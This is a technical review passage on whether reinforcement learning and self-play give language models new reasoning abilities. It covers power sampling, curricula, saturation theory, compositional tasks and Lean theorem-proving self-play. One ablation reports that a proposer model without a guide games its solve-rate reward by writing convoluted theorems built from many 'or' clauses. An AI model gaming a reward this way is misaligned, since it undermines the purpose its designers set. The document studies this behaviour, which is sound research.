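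### A few decisions that the base model would not make

If training only sharpens, sharpening the base model directly should work just as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by raising the probability of each complete response to a power and rescaling. For example, a power of 4 changes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to about 61%, 19% and 19%. Without any training, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on tasks like those the reinforcement-learning model was trained on, and sometimes beat it on others.

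*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling works less well on harder problems. The paper compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. On 120 harder problems from AIME, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

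They then built a hybrid of the base and trained models. At each position in a response, the hybrid compares the two models' most likely tokens. Where the tokens match, it samples from the base model. Where they differ, at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's token. The hybrid reached 18.4% on AIME, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

Some of this comes from the trained model's habit of starting with "Alright", since forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Later choices contributed more but were hard to imitate, and inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%. In one successful response, the hybrid added 404 and 405, and a borrowed "Wait" then led it to check for double counting. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model seems to have learned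 which continuation to choose at particular points, an effect that neither general sharpening nor a fixed habit reproduced.

These choices are more useful than the trained model's own results at large k suggest:

| Source and model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, base | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| Zhou, trained | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| Zhou, trained with penalty | 29.0 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
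| Zhang and colleagues, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

In both studies, the base model and the ordinarily trained model score within a point of each other at 256 attempts. The hybrid leads the trained model by 6.1 points, which is statistically significant, and the base model by 5.9 points, which narrowly misses significance. A model can therefore learn useful decisions while losing variety, and its pass@256 score shows only the combined effect.

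Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model couldn't reach. The hybrid has to run both models at every step, so it is a way to study the gain, not a training method.

### Moving the boundary with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provides the strongest evidence in this group that training can extend what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem and selected 20 to 43 problems that were near or just beyond the model's reach. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these problems. The model trained first on those solutions and then with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process for three rounds.

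Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points after the curriculum, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that their base models had solved.

Some of the 226 may be luck. A problem that the base model solves 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. And because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. But luck should produce losses as well as gains, and gains outnumbered losses by about six to one. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper's full curves sometimes show lower scores than its main results. For one model on AIME 2024, pass@256 is 50.0% in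 the curves and 60.0% in the main results.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. This alone makes it hard to claim that such training always narrows what a model can solve.

A teacher supplies the worked solutions, so the curriculum isn't a closed loop. Cai and colleagues didn't compare the curriculum with training on those solutions alone, so the experiment can't separate the teacher's contribution from the curriculum's. Still, the teacher provides only a few dozen solutions per round, far fewer than large-scale distillation would use.

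### Easier tasks as stepping stones

A self-play loop has no teacher, but it can generate easier tasks. Suppose a problem requires three independent steps, each of which the solver gets right 1% of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. In 8,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8%.

Training on this problem alone will almost certainly achieve nothing. But if the proposer writes separate tasks for the three steps, 8,000 attempts at each should produce about 80 correct solutions to learn from. If practice raises each success rate to 10%, the probability of solving the original problem becomes one in a thousand, and the chance of at least one success in 8,000 attempts is

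1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%.

The solver should now produce about eight correct solutions on average, which training can reinforce. The practice tasks take 24,000 attempts, whereas finding one solution by direct sampling would take a million on average. This may be why SOAR's easier questions helped a student with problems it had failed 128 times.

The example also shows that the dispute is partly about definitions. The base model already gave the solution nonzero probability, so one could call the whole process sharpening. But before training, the solver could not have found the solution with any realistic amount of compute, and now it can. If it learned a reusable procedure, this counts as a new computation in the sense used here.

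The calculation assumes that the solver can combine the steps once it has learned them, but it may need to practise combining them too. The proposer must also find the right steps, and a reward based on the solve rate does little to guide it towards them.

### When a model judges no better than it generates

One theory of saturation applies to models that check their own work. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are correct, and that the model, acting as judge, accepts a fraction a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

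ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The difference between this share and p is a simple form of the *generation–verification gap*, which Song and colleagues use to explain self-improvement. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero and filtering does not increase the share of right answers.

The gap can also close through training. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 of them correct, and, acting as judge, accepts 36 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones. A successor that reproduces the accepted answers is right 67% of the time. But if the judge keeps the same verdicts, it will accept everything the successor writes, including the wrong third, so a second round of filtering leaves accuracy at 67%.

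Another group of theorists, led by a different Huang from the one who led the R-Zero team, describes self-improvement as sharpening a model towards the responses it rates most highly. Once the model produces those responses by default, its own judgement can't improve it further. This account fits loops that rely on majority votes or confidence better than loops that use an interpreter or proof checker. An accurate outside verifier still rejects wrong answers however good the solver becomes, so saturation in those loops needs a different explanation.

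### Saturation with an accurate verifier

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) models self-improvement in rounds. In each round, the solver answers n questions once each, a verifier keeps the correct answers, and the solver trains to imitate them. A solver with accuracy x produces about nx accepted answers, so a better solver has more data to train on, which should improve it further.

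Their guarantee for the next round's accuracy, leaving out a small correction for sampling noise, is

F(x) = 1 − γ − K/√(nx).

Here γ is the share of questions on which the solver may do far worse than its average, and K is a constant that grows with the range of models that training could produce. Extra data helps less and less because of the square root. With illustrative values of γ = 0.05 and K/√n = 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 30% to 58%, 69% and 71% over three rounds, then levels off at about 71.3%. If the solver starts below about 5%, it accepts too few answers and the guaranteed accuracy falls each round. Four times as many questions would raise the limit to 84% and lower the minimum starting accuracy to about 1%.

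These figures are lower bounds, so a real solver may do better. The experiments show a similar pattern. On easy problems from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 18.9% to 35.2% in the first round and then levelled off at about 36%. On grade-school word problems, it fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the easy problems.

The amount of data also mattered. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B's score on the word problems fell from 27.5% to 23.5% over three rounds, but with 2,400 questions it rose to 30.7%. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised it further, to 32.9%.

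The theory also predicts when it helps to move from easy to hard tasks over successive rounds instead of using the same mixture each time. The guarantee is better for the curriculum under these conditions:

- The solver's initial accuracy is high enough to give it correct answers to learn from, but leaves room for improvement.
- Each round has enough questions. Below a critical number, the advantage disappears quickly.
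- The difficulty rises by moderate steps. If the steps are tiny, the curriculum hardly differs from the mixture, and if they are too large, the solver gets too few answers right at the next level.
- The size of these steps is predictable as the solver changes.

In an experiment on finding shortest paths through networks, the curriculum helped most when the solver's success rate on the easiest level was very roughly 1.15 to 1.4 times its rate on the next level. The curriculum usually began to outperform the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

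Separating the levels completely was often not the best choice. On problems with several additions and subtractions, Qwen3-8B scored 17.1 points higher than with the mixture when each round drew 87% of its questions from one level and the rest from the other two. With only one level per round, the gain was 10.6 points. On the task of finding the whole number nearest to a root, full separation scored 6.6 points lower than the mixture.

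In these experiments, the levels already existed. In self-play, the proposer has to create the next one.

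## When accepted tasks stop adding new computations

Harder tasks may require a procedure the solver lacks, or just more steps of one it already has. The solve rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. A small family of arithmetic tasks illustrates the difference.

### Billions of tasks, two operations

Consider expressions that add and subtract digits, such as (7 − 2) + (4 + 9). A full expression of depth 1 has two digits and one operation, which allows 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 expressions. A full expression of depth d + 1 joins two of depth d with a plus or a minus, so their number grows as

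N(d + 1) = 2 · N(d)².

There are 80,000 expressions at depth 2 and 12.8 billion at depth 3. All of them need the same two operations and the rule that inner brackets are worked out first. Depth 2 requires slightly harder arithmetic than depth 1 because intermediate results can be negative or have two digits, but further depth only makes the expressions longer.

Many of these expressions differ only in the order of their terms. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reduces each solution to a number puzzle to a canonical pattern, so that (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) count as the same pattern. Reducing these expressions the same way leaves eight patterns at depth 3, which differ only in how many of the eight digits the solver has to subtract.

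The last column below assumes that the solver gets each operation right 98% of the time and that its errors are independent.

| Depth | Operations | Expressions | Patterns | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 3 | 80,000 | 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 7 | 12.8 billion | 8 | 87% |
| 6 | 63 | about 10⁸³ | 64 | 28% |
| 7 | 127 | about 10¹⁶⁶ | 128 | 8% |

Absolute Zero rewards its proposer most for tasks with a solve rate of about 26%, so here it would write expressions of depth 6. If practice halves the solver's error rate to 1%, the solve rate rises to 53% at depth 6 and 28% at depth 7, so the proposer would move to depth 7. This could continue for a long time, with every task valid, different from the earlier ones and suitably difficult. The solver would become more reliable but learn no new procedure. These tasks repeat a skill at greater length, unlike R-Diverse's example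 of chickens and cars, which repeats one under new wording.

A limit on response length eventually stops even this. If the solver writes ten tokens per operation, an expression of depth 7 takes 1,270 tokens, so the solver can't finish it within a 1,000-token limit.

### When a shortcut counts as new

Suppose the solver now learns to multiply. An expression of depth 6 that adds 64 sevens takes 63 additions, or 630 tokens. A solver that recognises the repetition can write 7 × 64 = 448 in perhaps 20 tokens. It could already reach the answer by adding, so without a token limit it has only become faster. With a limit of 256 tokens, it can now solve a problem that it couldn't finish before. Multiplication is also reusable, since the same procedure works for 128 nines, so it counts as a new computation under that limit.

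Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a formal way to describe such savings. For a system in state r and a given task, let w_r(λ) be the least work with which the system can reach the required result when it receives at most λ symbols of additional input. The limit on input matters because a hint could otherwise replace the work. Now take two states, r⁺ and r⁻, that differ in only one stored component. If both can reach the result, the component saves

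Δ = w_r⁻(λ) − w_r⁺(λ).

If Δ is positive, the component is *work-reducing information*. In the example, r⁺ includes the ability to multiply, r⁻ is otherwise identical, and the saving is 630 − 20 = 610 tokens. The component also makes the result reachable within a budget b if

w_r⁺(λ) ≤ b < w_r⁻(λ),

and 20 ≤ 256 < 630 meets this condition. To credit the saving to learning, the system must have produced the component through earlier work and kept it, without receiving it again in the prompt.

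This matched comparison is stricter than most experiments. Training changes a solver's reliability, formatting and response length all at once, and nobody knows how to remove only multiplication from a neural network. The experiments below can therefore show that a trained solver does something within a budget that it couldn't do before, but they seldom isolate the component responsible.

Some shortcuts save more work as tasks grow. Sunehag's example is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell becomes 1 at each step if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 cell updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the contributions of the cells in between cancel, so the value after 1,024 steps depends only on the cell's own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to the right.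 A short program can scan along the row and compare the two, and its length stays the same however large the task. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of the square of that number.

Checking the result by simulation would take as much work as the shortcut saves. During training, an interpreter can run these simulations, and the solver doesn't have to repeat them afterwards.

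### A search that must end

Sunehag also describes a search that is certain to find the best routine up to a maximum length for a fixed set of tasks. The search tries every program within that length on every task. It alternates each program's steps with those of an exhaustive procedure that always finds an answer eventually, so a program that never halts can't block the search. It keeps the program that takes the least total work, including checking answers. The empty program is a candidate, so the result is never worse than the exhaustive procedure alone.

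A price on length can replace the fixed maximum. The search then minimises

W(z) + γ|z|,

where W(z) is the total work with routine z, |z| is its length and γ is the price per symbol. If the exhaustive procedure takes 600 steps and each symbol costs 2, no routine longer than 300 symbols can be worthwhile.

Sunehag doesn't apply this result to self-play, but it implies a limit there. If the tasks are fixed and routines have a maximum length, there are finitely many routines, and at least one requires the least total work. Once the solver has that routine, no other routine in the set can reduce the total further. A learner that improves gradually must also stop eventually, because each improvement cuts the number of steps by at least one, and that number can't fall below zero. Continued expansion therefore needs new tasks, longer routines or larger budgets for finding and running routines.

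A new task does not necessarily teach the solver a new computation. Expressions of depth 4 are new to a solver that has practised up to depth 3, but it can already evaluate them with its existing procedure. Practising a task can lead the solver to learn a routine only if the routine saves work on that task. A routine for adding copies of the same digit would save work on an expression that adds eight of them, but only ten of the 12.8 billion expressions of depth 3 do so. A proposer that wrote expressions at random would almost never produce one, although shorter repetitions, which offer smaller savings, would be more common.

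This argument shows that a fixed set of tasks must run out, but gives little indication of when. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ binary programs of up to 300 symbols, far too many to try, and the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model take up about 64 billion bits at the usual precision. When R-Zero plateaued early, its solver probably had not found the best routine that would fit in its weights. The tasks its proposer wrote and the solutions its solver happened to sample were much tighter limits. Sunehag also warns that a routine that saves work on the training tasks, such as a table of their answers, may not help with later ones.

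### Learning to nest functions

Nesting is itself a procedure that a solver may not know. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 string functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One sorts letters, for example, and another removes adjacent repeats. Applied in that order, they turn "banana" into "aaabnn" and then "abn".

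Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It solved problems with the function's code in view, then trained on its correct solutions with the code removed. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct final strings, again without showing the code. The tests used functions that the model had not practised in the second stage.

Further practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on more than two. Practice on two nested functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three and from 1% to 15% on four, although no training task had more than two. Practice on two nested functions by imitating correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, never raised accuracy on three above 2.6%.

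Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the model's errors. Without it, more than half of the failures on three nested functions came from ignoring the nesting. That error disappeared after the training, and most remaining mistakes were in single functions. The training also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown averaged about 17% on puzzles with three numbers, and 35% after practising nested string functions.

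The nesting rule is arguably a new computation. The model could hardly use it before training, and afterwards applied it to functions it had never combined in training. The trained model's lead also grew with more attempts. For five nested functions, it rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The improvements on three, four and five functions come from applying the same rule more times.

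It is less certain how new the rule was. Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of code with nested function calls, and the first stage, which contained only single functions, may have trained it to stop after one. Similarly, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) argues that when a model has been pretrained on so much data, it is hard to distinguish learning to combine functions from strengthening a pattern that pretraining already supports.

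### When practice on parts is enough

Later experiments give conflicting results on how much help a model needs before it can combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each skill but seldom helped with problems that required combining two. This matches what Yuan and colleagues saw after practice on single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their results. It trained a model with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. Even though the model could already solve each part, it improved only if it had first studied worked examples of two-part chains.

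One possible reason for the disagreement is that Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reward. When a model never completes a chain, there are no correct solutions to reward.

Some tasks that appear to combine several operations can be solved with just one. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, used programs that transform coloured grids with 119 basic operations. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a solver that knows the rotation doesn't have to combine the two mirrorings. Ma and Anand call such a program reducible. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on worked examples of two-step programs and then gave it 64 attempts at each new two-step task. The model solved 18.3%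 of the tasks after training on irreducible programs, compared with 0.6% after training on reducible ones.

Reinforcement learning produced no combinations when the model had studied only single operations. After the model had studied irreducible examples, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks it solved by 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts but made no difference at 256 or more. Ma and Anand conclude that reinforcement learning helped the model solve more tasks of a familiar depth but not deeper ones.

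A self-play gate could use the same test to reject tasks that have a shorter solution with known operations. Ma and Anand compared each program's behaviour with that of tens of thousands of simpler ones, which is practical in a language with 119 operations. No comparable list of simpler programs exists for Python, so a gate for Python tasks could reject a task only if it happened to find a shorter solution.

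Joining existing problems is a simpler way to create combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) links mathematics problems so that the solver needs the answer to one before it can solve the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. Both models could already solve many such chains, so the training seems to have made an existing skill more reliable. Training on linked problems may still be worthwhile, because *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

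### Longer solutions and new arrangements

Park and colleagues separate length from structure more carefully. They trained models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make the target 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, which they call length generalisation.

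In another run, they removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number extensions such as A/(B + C) + D. The model learned to use these patterns anyway. The base model could write them too, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as training used. The trained model had learned when a particular arrangement of familiar operations would work. Learning this is a modest advance, but it is closer to a new computation than solving a longer puzzle is.

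Structure also affected difficulty among puzzles of the same length, which a count of operations would rate as equally hard. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote four-number solutions with a final division, it was right 88% of the time if it divided an expression containing two numbers by an expression containing the other two, but only 61% if it divided one number by an expression containing the other three. In the second case, the model has to commit to the division before it has worked out the divisor.

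### Compressing steps to fit a token limit

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings according to known rules, so there was no uncertainty about its earlier training. In one example, two of the rules let it replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so it could shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems exceeded this limit by one to four steps.

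The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it, but reinforcement learning led the model to valid ones. Some replaced "bae" directly with "a", which the study calls a macro, and others carried out independent replacements at the same time. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Most of the macros used late in training were ones the model had found earlier.

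Even with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. A model trained to imitate correct solutions improved faster at first but then levelled off.

The difference seems to come from what each method does with failures. Suppose that n of G attempts succeed, and that a particular rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO encourages the rewrite if

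k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive and discourages it if negative. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the result is ½ − 1 = −½. GRPO therefore makes the rewrite less likely, while imitation copies it along with the rest of the successful attempt.

Macros became common only if the model's earlier training had included many runs of consecutive shortening steps. A similar number of these steps scattered among other moves was not enough. The model built its macros from sequences it had already learned.

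Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary tokens and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning under a limit of 128 tokens, rewarding correct final answers. In the table, ⊕ means "exactly one is true", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

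| Shortcut | Needed in training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not memorised particular strings. Through practice, it learned the shortcuts that the tasks required and extended them to the third shortcut, which also removes a part with a constant value. It never used the fourth, which works for a different reason.

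Of these experiments, this study gives the clearest evidence of new computations under a fixed budget. As with multiplication, the solver learned a shorter route to answers that were available in principle. But some of the improvement was probably just greater reliability, because the original string-rewriting model solved only 10 of 16 problems in the easiest group within 1,024 attempts, even though the step-by-step solutions to those problems fit within the limit.

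### From 16-digit to 100-digit addition

Self-training can also continue for many rounds with very little change in procedure. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-million-parameter model on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems with numbers one digit longer and trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, with no further correct answers from outside and no apparent saturation.

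Addition with digits in the usual order needed a filter that removed answers much shorter than the others, since missing digits were a common error. With the filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. Multiplication, in which the model wrote out its intermediate steps, also needed a filter that kept only answers on which several models agreed. Five separately trained models averaged 31% on products of five- and six-digit numbers, but when at least four agreed, their answer was right 93.3% of the time. With both filters, the models progressed from five-digit to ten-digit factors. In mazes, filtering by agreement among three models extended the longest solvable path from 9 moves to 30.

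Without adequate filtering, errors in one round lowered the accuracy of the next until performance collapsed. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. The models also tended to repeat their mistakes, although they could tolerate more wrong answers in later rounds than in early ones.

The accepted tasks are mostly longer uses of old procedures. Adding 100-digit numbers takes the same carrying rule as adding 16-digit ones, and an expression of depth 7 takes the same operations as one of depth 3. A chart of the longest solvable sum would still show steady progress, so the absence of a plateau isn't enough to establish expansion.

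Over successive rounds, however, the model could add numbers that exceeded its longest training sums by more and more digits. It may have gradually replaced a method of addition that worked only for short numbers with a more general one. That would count as one new computation, learned over many rounds.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can propose tasks, because Lee and colleagues chose the problems and the order of difficulty, and the model supplied only the answers. The next level was easy to specify because a number can always have another digit, but the researchers note that mathematics in general has no such simple scale.

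### New relative to a budget

The definition of a new computation includes a budget because, with unlimited time and attempts, none of these procedures would count as new. Every program is a combination of a few primitive operations, and multiplication is repeated addition. The definition also requires a computation to be reusable, since otherwise each memorised answer would count as new under a budget of a single token. The term therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated budget and family of tasks.

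Sunehag counts work in the system under test and measures description length on a separate reference machine, so the 610 tokens that multiplication saves don't depend on the language used to describe it. But the limit on routine length in the finite search does depend on the language, because multiplication might take one symbol in a language that includes it and 40 in a language that doesn't. The shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be larger than the whole routine.

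The choice of budget is harder to defend, since a string-rewriting problem that exceeds the limit by one step would need no shortcut if the limit were slightly higher. It helps to check how the number of steps a shortcut saves grows with the size of the task. A macro that turns two steps into one lets a solver finish tasks up to twice as long, but so would doubling the token limit. Multiplication saves a larger share of the steps as the task grows. Adding 2ᵈ sevens one at a time takes 2ᵈ − 1 additions, so doubling the limit raises the depth d by about one. Written multiplication takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d, so doubling the limit roughly doubles d.

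The macros in the string and circuit experiments each merge a fixed number of steps, so a larger token limit could provide much of the same benefit. Multiplication and the cell-row shortcut save more steps as tasks grow, so no fixed increase in the limit can match them. None of these experiments shows a model discovering a shortcut of that kind through its own practice.

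## What long self-play runs have achieved in mathematics, code and games

Most of the loops described so far ran for a few iterations or a few hundred updates, too short to show whether expansion lasts, and some stalled even within that time. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on labels it had produced itself. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third iteration, and further iterations improved it little or not at all.

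Formal mathematics suits long runs better because Lean checks every proof exactly. Researchers can also give the loop a *target set*, a fixed collection of hard problems from outside the loop, and count how many the solver eventually proves.

### Two hundred rounds on 3,323 theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which CompassPlay later adapted. They started from a large collection of mathematics problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. They removed problems that two other provers solved too easily and problems whose negation one of those provers could prove. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining problems at random and had a language model discard those it judged unprovable, which left 3,323 targets.

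Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean, act as solver, proposer and *guide*. In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the statement and writes one easier theorem that should help prove it. The solver also attempts this theorem eight times, and Lean checks all the proofs.

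The proposer's reward for a theorem is the product of two factors:

R = R_solve · R_guide.

The first factor is one minus the solve rate. It is zero if every attempt failed or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in that round. The second factor comes from the guide, which compares the new theorem with its target. It rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. Then

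R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole factor to zero. Suppose a theorem has relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The guide's factor is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 out of a possible 7.

The solver's update makes correct proofs more likely, but only for theorems that the solver proves in at most half of its attempts, so easy theorems drop out of training. Bailey and colleagues call this objective REINFORCE^½. They also used it as their baseline because it was the strongest of three reinforcement learning methods they tried on the targets alone.

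### How far the run got

The main measure is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once. To estimate where it would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of attempts generated so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate and A is the level the curve approaches. At C = C_mid the solver has made half its total gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises.

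The fitted limit for SGS was 67.1%, 7% higher than for the baseline, reinforcement learning alone. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data gave limits with a standard deviation of 1.1%, so the advantage is well outside the uncertainty of the fit. SGS also passed the baseline's fitted limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

But a sigmoid always levels off, so the fit assumes the ceiling it estimates and can't test whether self-play could continue without one. On these figures, about a third of the targets would remain unproved however long the run lasted, although some may be impossible to prove because of translation errors that the filters missed.

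The baseline never proved 1,346 of the targets. SGS proved about 130 of these, or almost 10%, and was still making progress on them late in the run. The comparison somewhat favours SGS, because it had 8 million attempts and the baseline had 4 million. It also covers only targets that the baseline failed to prove, and a repeat of the baseline would probably prove a few of those by luck.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved with four attempts per target. By then, the smaller model had attempted each target more than a thousand times and trained on its successes. This is good evidence that long training on a fixed list of targets works, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is the better prover in general.

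The practice theorems seem to have helped. Among the last 300 targets the solver proved, the share of rounds with a suitable practice theorem for a given target rose as the solver got closer to first proving it. Part of that rise could be because a stronger solver proves more practice theorems anyway. The run also doesn't show whether the solver learned new proof methods or became reliable enough at familiar steps to chain more of them together. Either way, progress lasted far longer than in R-Zero or Absolute Zero.

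### What each part of the system prevented

Bailey and colleagues removed or changed one part of SGS after another, and each version failed in its own way.

In the first version, the proposer was given a fixed request for an interesting theorem instead of an unsolved target, and was rewarded only according to the solve rate. It learned to write many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than the baseline did. This is the clearest evidence so far that suitable difficulty alone doesn't make generated theorems useful for proving the targets.

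The second version kept the targets but dropped the guide. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began producing many more theorems that the solver could train on, but over 80% of them had conclusions made of several clauses joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. A statement of this kind is true if any one of its clauses is true, so it is easy to write one that can be proved. The solver still has to find the right clause, which probably explains why some attempts failed and the proposer kept earning its reward.

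For one target about side lengths, the full system wrote a version that assumed the lengths were in a particular order, which is one of the cases a proof needs. Without the guide, the proposer turned the same target into a convoluted set of alternatives.

The fitted limit without the guide was 65.5%, 1.6 points lower. That difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1% uncertainty, although the full system was ahead throughout training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the proposer an unsolved target, and a smaller part from the guide. CompassPlay's corrected reward sped up the same loop, but the loop proved about as many targets in the end, which also suggests that improving the proposer's reward mainly saves computation.

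In the third version, the proposer was given the targets but never trained. This version beat the baseline but did worse than the version without a guide. The number of useful practice theorems fell steadily as the solver mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer wrote, eventually leaving the solver with only the targets to train on, as in the baseline. SCOPE's solver also stopped improving early when its proposer was frozen.

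The fourth version switched the solver's training to CISPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares the attempts within a group. The solver's entropy collapsed, so it proved most theorems either every time or never, and the proposer received almost no reward. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. The proposer stopped learning because of a fault in the solver's training, but this failure could easily be mistaken for a lack of good tasks. Bailey and colleagues expect that CISPO could work with an added reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the base model.

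SGS relied on people to shape its guide as well as to supply its targets. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and added penalties for the flaws they saw. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the base model produced a readable score only about half the time. The guide then stayed fixed, and they think it would have to learn too before the method could solve the hardest problems.

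### Conjectures near theorems already proved

SGS grew out of *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), an earlier system by two of the same researchers. *STP* trained one model both to propose conjectures and to prove them. The proposer learns from its earlier conjectures that the solver could only just prove, so the conjectures become harder as the solver improves. The solver trains by expert iteration, generating proofs and imitating the correct ones.

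In Lean, STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of formal problems. The previous best result with expert iteration was 13.1%. The final model proved 65.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard benchmark, within 3,200 attempts each. It proved only 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a difficult university competition.

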